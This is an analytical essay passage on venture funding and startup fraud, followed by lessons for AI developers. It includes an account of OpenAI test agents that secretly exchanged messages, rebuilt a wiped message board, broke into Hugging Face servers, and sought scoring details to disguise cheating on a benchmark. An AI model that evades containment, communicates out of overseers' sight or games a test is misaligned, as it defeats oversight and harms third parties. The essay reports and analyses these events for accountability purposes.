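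Shareholders sued 8.6% of the venture-backed companies and 3.4% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for industry, year, size and revenue growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points. Their headline figure of 54% is that gap divided by the average rate for all the companies, about 8%. Dividing by the rate for only the companies without venture money would give a larger figure. In the November version, the gap was 4.8 points, or 59% (Dyck and colleagues).

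Most of the gap came from the years 2013 to 2023. From 2002 to 2012, any gap was too small to distinguish from chance. If venture funding always encouraged fraud to the same degree, the gap should have been similar in both periods, so venture funding or the companies it supported may have changed.

The gap may exist because investors choose founders who are more likely to lie. To test this, the researchers used the amount of venture money available in a company's home state around the time it was founded. A plentiful local supply makes a company more likely to get venture funding, whatever its founder is like. The gap grew under this test. But states with a lot of venture money, such as California, may differ in other ways that affect fraud, including how much local business culture tolerates exaggeration.

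More fundamentally, lawyers usually file these class actions after a share price drops sharply. Venture-backed companies often list while their prospects are very uncertain, so their share prices may fall further than other companies' even when nobody has lied. Adjusting for size and growth only partly corrects for this.

*Who cooks the books in China, and does it pay?* (2015) looked for fraud without relying on lawsuits. It compared the accounts that private Chinese technology companies had given to two different government agencies at the same time. Companies with venture funding were 19% more likely to commit fraud by this measure. Companies that falsified their books were also considerably more likely to win a government innovation grant, so the lies may have been aimed at officials rather than investors. China's rules and investors differ from America's, but the result agrees with the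 studies that relied on lawsuits.

### Boards, investors and the timing of fraud

The researchers then asked which venture-backed startups turn to fraud. They followed 78,852 of them year by year from founding and tried to predict when a fraud would begin, rather than when someone would discover it. About 7 in every 10,000 startups began a fraud in an average year.

Startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors had control or shared it. Because fraud is rare, that is roughly five extra frauds a year among 10,000 companies. Hebert, a co-author, reports 90% on a personal website for the same 614 cases, so the exact figure seems to depend on small choices in the analysis.

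The other main patterns also concern who was watching the founder:

- When investors owned 10% less of the company, fraud was 22% more likely.
- Each additional investor was associated with an 8.4% increase. With many small shareholders, each has less reason to do the checking.
- Fraud was also 8.4% more likely when the share of investors who were not traditional venture firms, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, was ten percentage points higher.

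Some terms that protect investors were also associated with more fraud. Suppose investors pay $20 million for half of a company that is later sold for $40 million. With a standard liquidation preference, the founders get $20 million. If the investors are entitled to twice their money back first, they take all $40 million and the founders get nothing. In a sale for $80 million, the founders would get $40 million under either arrangement. Founders with the harsher terms gain nothing from an honest, modest sale, so they have little to lose by gambling on a much larger one. Fraud was 15% more likely when the share of a startup's money raised on such terms was ten percentage points higher. These terms are rare, though, so they can't explain most cases.

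A 10% higher valuation was also associated with a 28% higher likelihood of fraud, which the researchers attribute mostly to pressure to meet investors' expectations. Weiss and Radoynovska (2026) describe what that pressure can lead to in *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley*, which uses court records of founders prosecuted between 2000 and 2023. They found that founders built up a false appearance of fast growth and then had to protect it. How elaborate the deception became depended on the gap between what audiences expected and how the company was doing. But they studied only prosecuted founders, so their research can't show how many others faced the same gap and told the truth.

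### Does this clear the founders?

Dyck and colleagues also tested whether founders' backgrounds predicted fraud. Solo founders were 18% more likely to commit it, perhaps because they had no co-founder to object. Age, gender and attendance at a top university made little difference. Five measures of a startup's ownership and control explained about 5.6 times as much as five facts about its founders.

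That claim goes further than the evidence allows. A database can record a founder's age and university but not whether the founder is honest. None of the five facts would have shown Elizabeth Holmes's decision to continue a study that used an unreliable device on dying cancer patients.

Fraud was more likely to begin in years when founders controlled the board than in other years at the same startup. This is the better evidence against blaming character alone, because a founder's basic character presumably changes less from year to year than the makeup of the board. But a founder who already plans to deceive people may try to gain control first, and the researchers acknowledge that these results are correlations.

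In another test, venture-backed companies that had just gone public were 80% more likely to face a fraud suit if their shares had unequal voting rights. This result fits the famous cases, since Kalanick and Adam Neumann both held shares with extra votes, though neither was convicted of fraud.

### When money is plentiful

The study's most direct evidence that funding conditions themselves contribute to fraud concerns the supply of money. When investors have more money than good companies to put it in, they may check less carefully and concede more to founders. The researchers measured how expensive startups in each industry were in the year a company raised its first venture round. When prices were one standard deviation above average, the chance of a later fraud was 27% higher, even after the researchers adjusted for the price investors had paid for that particular startup.

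An exciting new technology could both raise startup prices and attract dishonest founders, so the researchers looked at money flowing into buyout funds over the previous three years. These funds buy established companies, but pension funds and endowments often increase their commitments to buyout and venture funds together, and the extra money can raise startup prices without any change in the startups. When the researchers used only this variation in prices, the increase in fraud was 139% instead of 27%.

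The two estimates are too far apart for the exact size of the effect to be reliable. They imply that a hotter market raises the share of startups that eventually commit fraud from about 0.9% to between 1.2% and 2.2%, which leaves almost 98% without a known fraud even at the higher estimate.

### Why investors might accept the risk

Broughman and Wansley's theory of "risk-seeking governance" explains why investors would knowingly give up oversight. In an invented example of the conflict they describe, a founder owns 20% of a startup and must choose between two plans. The cautious plan will certainly make the company worth $100 million. The bold plan has a 10% chance of making it worth $2 billion and a 90% chance of ruining it, so it is worth twice as much on average. A fund with twenty such companies would choose the bold plan every time and expect about two of them to reach $2 billion. The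 founder has only one company and may well prefer a certain $20 million to a 90% chance of nothing.

The fund therefore has to make risk-taking less frightening for the founder, and Broughman and Wansley argue that it does so through an unwritten bargain. The founder can sell some shares early if the company grows, keep the job if it struggles, and expect a soft landing if it fails. Neumann's treatment at WeWork resembles this, since he had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from his shares before the failed listing and then received a large payout for leaving. Because such bargains are unwritten, it is hard to tell whether investors were honoring one or had simply lost a negotiation.

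Leniency also makes sense in Banerjee and Szydlowski's model, but for the opposite reason. The model predicts that founders who don't fear dismissal will take fewer reckless risks.

The findings on fraud don't fully fit either theory. Fraud was more common when founders controlled the board, which counts against the idea that security makes founders behave better. But a secure founder might choose sensible projects and still find it easier to falsify the accounts. The finding on harsh repayment terms supports Banerjee and Szydlowski's view that founders gamble more when they have less to gain from a modest success. Yet in their model, founders who own more of the company take fewer bad risks, whereas fraud was more common when investors owned less. Founders with larger stakes usually have more votes too, so the data can't easily separate the effects of ownership and control.

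Tolerating some fraud may also be in investors' interest. Preventing all of it would require close supervision of every founder, which might drive away one whose company would have repaid the whole fund. Dyck and colleagues accept this possibility but raise two concerns. Dishonest startups can take money that honest ones would have used better, and investors don't bear the harm that fraud does to customers or patients. In a shorter article, *Venture capital has a fraud problem*, they call for better governance and argue that accountability is compatible with innovation.

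### Evidence that venture investors can be good supervisors

Older research is more favorable to venture capital. Dyck and colleagues cite a study by Baker and Gompers of companies that went public up to 1987, which found that the boards of venture-backed companies were more independent than those of other companies. Hochberg found that venture-backed companies from 1983 to 1994 adopted better governance after going public.

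These results don't necessarily conflict with the newer ones. Investors controlled the board after the second funding round at 60% of startups in 2003 but 25% in 2013. Venture funding may have become more dangerous as investors gave up control, which would fit the lack of a significant gap in fraud suits before 2013. Startups also began staying private longer and raising money from more kinds of investors during those years, so board control is unlikely to be the only reason.

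### Founders who raise money again

To see whether investors shun founders accused of fraud, Dyck and colleagues matched each one with a similar founder who had never been accused. The founders in each pair had the same gender, sector, number of previous startups and time at their current company, and were close in age. Over the next six years, the accused founders started an average of 0.017 more venture-backed companies than their matches, which is practically no difference.

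If the comparison includes founders whose cases courts dismissed, investors may have had good reason to ignore some of the charges. It also counts new companies without showing how much money they raised or on what terms. Investors might, for example, fund an accused founder again but insist on controlling the board.

Parker Conrad founded Rippling, which also makes software for managing staff, in 2016, the year he resigned from Zenefits. Investors valued it at $16.8 billion in 2025. In 2022 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz reportedly invested about $350 million in Flow, Neumann's new apartment rental company, before it had opened for business. Both men could still raise very large sums after leaving a company under pressure over serious management failures. Neither is a clear example of investors forgiving fraud, because the SEC accused Conrad only of negligence and the authorities did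 not charge Neumann with fraud.

Backing frauds does seem to hurt venture firms. *Disciplining Delegated Monitors* (Tian, Udell and Yu, 2015) found that financial markets penalized venture firms whose companies committed fraud around their stock market listings. Its data end in 2005, before founder-friendly terms became common. According to *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, venture firms that a startup has deceived then invest in fewer new startups than similar firms do. A founder can still go to a different firm, though, and the deceived firm may turn away honest founders.

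### From fraud to physical danger

Studies of fraud can't show whether venture funding makes products or workplaces more dangerous. Economists have studied how other kinds of financial pressure affect safety, mostly at larger and older companies.

A shortage of money appears to make companies less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates rose when a company's debts grew or its cash flow fell, and declined when it received extra cash. In a 2017 study of product recalls, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. Startups with large venture investments usually have little debt and plenty of cash. On this evidence alone, venture money might make a young company safer, because the company can afford to wait and to hire safety staff.

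Pressure to meet a target may affect safety even when a company has money. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates were higher at listed companies that just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group also showed signs of heavier workloads and cuts in discretionary spending. This is closer to what happened at Uber, which could easily have paid for a second person in each test car but wanted to put more cars on the road.

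Knowing what type of investor owns a company isn't enough to predict its safety either. Gupta, Howell and colleagues found that ownership by private equity funds, which buy whole companies and often borrow heavily to do so, raised the death rate of short-stay nursing home patients by about 11%. Yet Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that workplace injuries fell substantially after such funds bought listed companies. One possible reason is that worker injuries cost the employer money through insurance and lost labor, while a nursing home can cut nurses and keep most of its income. If so, the same investors might improve safety where accidents reduce their profits and neglect it where the harm falls on patients or bystanders instead.

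## Product and testing lessons applied to AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The break-in resembles Uber's crash in Tempe because both companies were testing an unfinished system with some of its usual protections switched off.

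The lessons of Theranos and Juul are harder to apply to AI developers. Anyone can try a chatbot and see what it can do, but the public could never do that with the Theranos machine. Chatbots also don't contain an addictive drug, as Juul's e-cigarettes did with nicotine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that stop its released models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the agents could do. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the open internet.

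OpenAI had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hugging Face said they had also accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

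OpenAI published a technical report in August that shows how many chances it had to stop earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the test can continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents overload a file server. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, closes the flaws it knows about and resumes testing |
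| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 to 20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but the alert came six days after the attack ended, and OpenAI connected the two only after comparing notes with Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

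### How far the Tempe comparison holds

Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking because the two companies' systems interfered with each other. OpenAI had a better reason for removing its filters, since a test cannot measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try.

That reason applies only to the protections that block a model's actions. OpenAI's products also use an automatic reviewer that flags dangerous behavior. When the company later ran this reviewer on records from the incident, it flagged many of the agents' actions. A reviewer that only alerted staff could presumably have run during the test without spoiling the measurement. OpenAI also found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These results may be somewhat optimistic because, like Volvo's simulations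 of the Tempe crash, they come from a company testing its own safeguards after the event.

Both companies also relied heavily on people who could not watch everything. OpenAI runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for staff to follow any of them closely, according to Reuters' sources cited by Security Affairs. The Uber operator had almost no warning from the car, but OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The staff on call had time to think, and they let the test go on. When the file server failed a week later, the leaders handling the problem did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages, although another team had noticed them in May. OpenAI needed someone with all the information and the authority to stop the test, which more alarms would not have provided.

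The two systems also failed differently. Uber's software misread the road, while OpenAI's agents searched for gaps in the controls around them and shared what they found. OpenAI wiped their message board and repaired the server in early July, but two days later the agents had built another board by a different route (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI concluded that it needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". The NTSB wanted the same redundancy from Uber, but the standard is harder to meet for OpenAI because a safeguard around a capable agent has to withstand an attack, whereas a second set of brakes only has to work when the first set fails.

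### Who investigated

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, at the company's invitation and without payment, whereas the NTSB spent 20 months on the Tempe crash. They concentrated on one week in July, and their assignment did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information, though the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

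Even this narrow inquiry corrected OpenAI's account. OpenAI had said in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted another gap: OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

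METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace the misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

### Deadlines as a cause

The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the break-in, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed, according to the passage that the AI critic Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI said it was committed to safety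 and acted promptly on reported problems.

This evidence is more direct than the evidence about Tempe, because executives gave a release date as the reason not to slow down. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch depended on that model passing its test. Deadlines for other models may still have left OpenAI with weak monitoring across all its testing. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial. OpenAI was also seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model that July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

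Members of OpenAI's safety team had made a similar complaint in 2024, saying they felt pressed to rush a new testing procedure for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the testing began, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. A safety employee who left in the fall of 2026 also blamed a fast-paced culture for raising the risk of failures (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). A Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks is weaker evidence, because OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

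None of this shows that investors set the deadlines. OpenAI's rival Anthropic and Facebook's owner Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic grew on private investment much as OpenAI did, but Meta pays for its AI work largely from advertising profits. So this kind of failure evidently doesn't require venture money. A race between developers could explain all three cases, and so could the difficulty of containing such capable systems.

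OpenAI afterward shut down the prototype, accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls, and delayed its next model, Astra, which it has since released. It could presumably have accepted some of that delay in June.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. It says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. It also says that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap matters, but the numbers depend on what counts as losing control. An agent that briefly opens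 a forbidden website has done something far less serious than what the agents did in July.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The events at Anthropic and Meta support the first part of that reply, but they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

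The state is seeking fines of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct. But an order to change how it tests models would probably affect the company more than a fine.

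Arizona brought no comparable suit against Uber, although one of Uber's cars killed someone. Arizona had asked Uber for almost no safety information, while OpenAI had made public promises that a prosecutor could compare with its conduct. A company that had promised less would have been harder to sue for deception, which gives companies an unfortunate incentive to promise less.

### Claims about ability and claims about safety

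Theranos kept its machine away from anyone who might test it properly. Frontier developers sell access to their models for a small fee or give it away, and outside researchers run their own tests within hours of a release, so they would soon expose a made-up ability. The models also reply to millions of people in seconds, which workers secretly writing the answers could not do. A developer can still choose flattering tests or describe an unreleased model that outsiders cannot try.

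Claims about safety are much harder to check. An outsider can try to make a released chatbot misbehave, but can't see how well the company isolates its test systems, who reads the alerts, or how often agents have escaped. Before July 2026, OpenAI's customers had no practical way to check that its test environments were secure.

Theranos ran outside accuracy checks on different machines from the ones it used for patients. Similarly, a safety test of a finished chatbot reveals little about an unfiltered model inside the company. Theranos hid the substitution, whereas OpenAI discloses that models in internal tests lack the protections in its products.

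OpenAI and Anthropic have both since given outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

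Embedded assessors of this kind could have exposed the deception at Theranos quickly, since one week in the laboratory would have shown which machines were running the tests. Their findings come closer than any company document to the independent evidence that Theranos investors lacked. But the developer still chooses its assessors and agrees with them on what they will examine. Anthropic compared its embedded METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, although those examiners work for the government and a bank can't end their access.

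The limits on publication are partly reasonable. Details of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, and a developer has real trade secrets, as Theranos claimed to have. But a delay could last until after a model's launch, when the findings would be less useful. Wijk and colleagues sensibly stated at the top of their report whether OpenAI had redacted anything important, so readers at least know when to be suspicious.

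### Startups accused of faking AI

Smaller companies that build products on AI have found it easier to claim abilities their products lack. Nate, a shopping startup, told investors that its app used AI to complete purchases on almost any website. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They said the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. Investors had put more than $40 million into the company. The alleged deception resembles the staged demonstrations at Theranos. Customers who received the right item couldn't tell whether software or a person had placed the order, but investors could have asked for the server records.

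Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, said its AI made building an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza. It became insolvent in 2025. A story then spread online that 700 engineers in India had been posing as its AI. Former employees disputed this, and the company had some working AI tools, although it also relied on many human programmers. The accusation that it overstated its revenue has better support. According to press reports, Builder.ai cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. Overstating revenue is an old kind of false claim, and an auditor could have caught it without knowing anything about AI.

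### Teenagers and chatbots

Character.AI, a startup that lets people talk with invented characters, drew many teenagers before it had strong protections for them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. Other families later sued too. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, which were its main product. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month.

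The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that GPT-4o, whose safety testing had been hurried, encouraged their son instead of getting him help. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company introduced parental controls that September and later added software that estimates a user's age. Bonta said then that he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

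By November 2026 at least eight states had sued OpenAI, accusing ChatGPT of hurting children, giving adults dangerous medical advice and coaching people to harm themselves or others, Boone reported. Florida sued on June 1, naming the chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. It brought ten claims and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General says that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of safety, collected minors' data without meaningful parental oversight and caused "behavioral addiction". OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

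### Where the comparison with nicotine works

Juul and the chatbot companies released products that were useful to many adults without first showing a regulator that the products were safe for teenagers. They strengthened their protections after teenagers were using the products and public criticism had grown. Character.AI then barred minors from its main product, which went further than Juul did in 2018, when it kept its popular mint pods in shops. The ban still depends on how well Character.AI can tell who is a minor.

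Addiction is the weakest part of the comparison. Nicotine causes physical dependence, and the FDA can measure how much of it reaches a user's blood. Doctors have no agreed diagnosis for chatbot addiction. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about three in ten American teenagers used chatbots every day, close to the share of high school vapers who vaped daily. But daily use is a sign of dependence in vapers and not necessarily in chatbot users, who may be doing homework.

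Some people become unhealthily attached to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users of all ages, that is about 1.2 million people. In a four-week study of about 1,000 adults by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used a chatbot most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

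The most serious allegations involve harm that doesn't depend on addiction. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager can do terrible harm in a single conversation, even if the teenager has no habit of using it. This is closer to a failed safeguard than to a product that creates dependence while working as designed. It calls for different remedies, such as ending a dangerous conversation or alerting a parent, because limits on daily use would do little to prevent it.

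Juul and chatbot developers have different financial motives too. Juul made money from every pod a teenager bought, but a teenager who talks to a free chatbot for hours adds to the developer's computing bill and may never pay. Long conversations can still help a startup if it sells advertising or if investors judge it by how much time people spend on the product. Developers' internal records may show whether any of them kept a feature because it held teenagers' attention. Plaintiffs built much of their case against Juul from that company's internal records.

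## Investor, board and regulator lessons applied to AI developers

Better tests and outside assessors help only if someone can act on what they find. In June 2017, five investors with about 40% of Uber's votes made its chief executive resign within a day. OpenAI's directors had clearer legal authority than Uber's investors when they tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back in five days.

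### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make advanced AI benefit humanity. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control and chose their own successors. OpenAI capped investors' profits and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026).

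On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the decision only moments before. Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers pressed for his return. One manager told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. A director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

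Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them. On November 22 the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

OpenAI's directors could fire Sam Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay. Many employees owned shares, and Thrive was about to lead a purchase of some of those shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so his removal could cost employees a lot of money. Many were also loyal to him, and the directors gave them little explanation that week. At Uber, by contrast, keeping Travis Kalanick as chief executive threatened the value of the shares. Investors got their way both times, which suggests that they will restrain a founder whose conduct endangers their returns. These cases give much less reason to expect investors to act when the danger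 is to other people.

It is unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they feared Altman was releasing products too hastily. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, and in May 2026 a federal jury ruled against OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk in his lawsuit, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

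Fried and Reiter argue that directors who answer to nobody can harm investors and defeat their own purpose. One of their examples is OpenAI, where Altman stayed, while two apparently safety-minded leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left to start competitors. The other is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to end sales in Israel. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli seller permanent rights. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's directors might have done better if they had shown staff their evidence and found a successor first.

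### Who controls OpenAI now

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the nonprofit. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but appoints every director. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and staff own 47%. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation picks their replacements.

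On safety and security matters, OpenAI's corporate charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. Nobody independent of Uber's managers had that kind of power over its test cars. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops its models. For an accident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, that review matters more than the power to halt releases, because the agents involved were still in testing.

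The weak point is that nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although the committee's chair does not. Staff could also threaten to leave again if the board dismissed another chief executive. But the attorneys general, who don't depend on the company's staff or investors, can now apparently intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who neglect its mission.

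### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, divides control as follows:

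- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors.
- The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Public investors share the other 49.9%.
- Business partners, including Amazon and Google, mostly hold shares without votes.

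Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders can keep their joint vote even after giving away 98% of their shares, Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The joint vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. The board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports, so shareholders would still struggle to replace the directors quickly.

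The founders' votes are therefore far more secure than Kalanick's 16%. The important difference from WeWork, where Adam Neumann could choose the whole board, is that the trustees could in principle elect directors willing to dismiss Amodei.

Whether the trustees could enforce that depends on who can overrule them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the company's lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original design, in which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" that protects investors but weakens the trustees. The trust's agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under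 the new structure. If so, the trust is weakest when founders and staff unite against it, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

Anthropic's trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Theranos's board was also full of eminent people who couldn't judge its product. But the trustees mainly choose directors, and one of the two members of the safety committee on Anthropic's board runs the drugmaker Novartis, whose products need regulators' approval before sale.

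In 2025, about 41% of newly listed American companies had shares with unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Dyck and colleagues, however, found more fraud suits at newly listed venture-backed companies with unequal votes. These findings are compatible, because a company can reward its shareholders well and still be badly supervised, but neither measures harm to outsiders.

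### What the listing adds

In its filing, Anthropic told the public who holds its votes and how much money it has. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz complains that it discussed them only briefly and played down what it would sacrifice for safety.

That warning did not stop the sale. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). WeWork's prospectus frightened investors because it described losses that would fall on them, whereas a catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no Anthropic stock. Public shareholders also "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, so those who object can do little except sell.

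Large cash reserves weaken outsiders' power to discipline a company. Neumann had to leave WeWork partly because it was about to run short of cash. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before its listing at $131 billion, which implies about $248 billion afterward, so Anthropic can ignore a nervous investor for much longer than WeWork could. It will still need customers and probably investors, because it has promised to spend around $800 billion on computing, more than three times the cash it would have after the listing.

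Published accounts still won't show failed safety tests or unread alerts, so finding those is left to the evaluators inside the company.

### Companies that ask for rules

Unlike Uber, which hid its cars from inspectors, Amodei has asked the government to send inspectors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access inside the leading developers. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block dangerous training.

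Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to benefit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones. But the proposals target frontier developers, and a compulsory wait would hold back whichever company was ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then winning the race. A wait that applied to everyone might therefore slow Anthropic somewhat but protect its lead.

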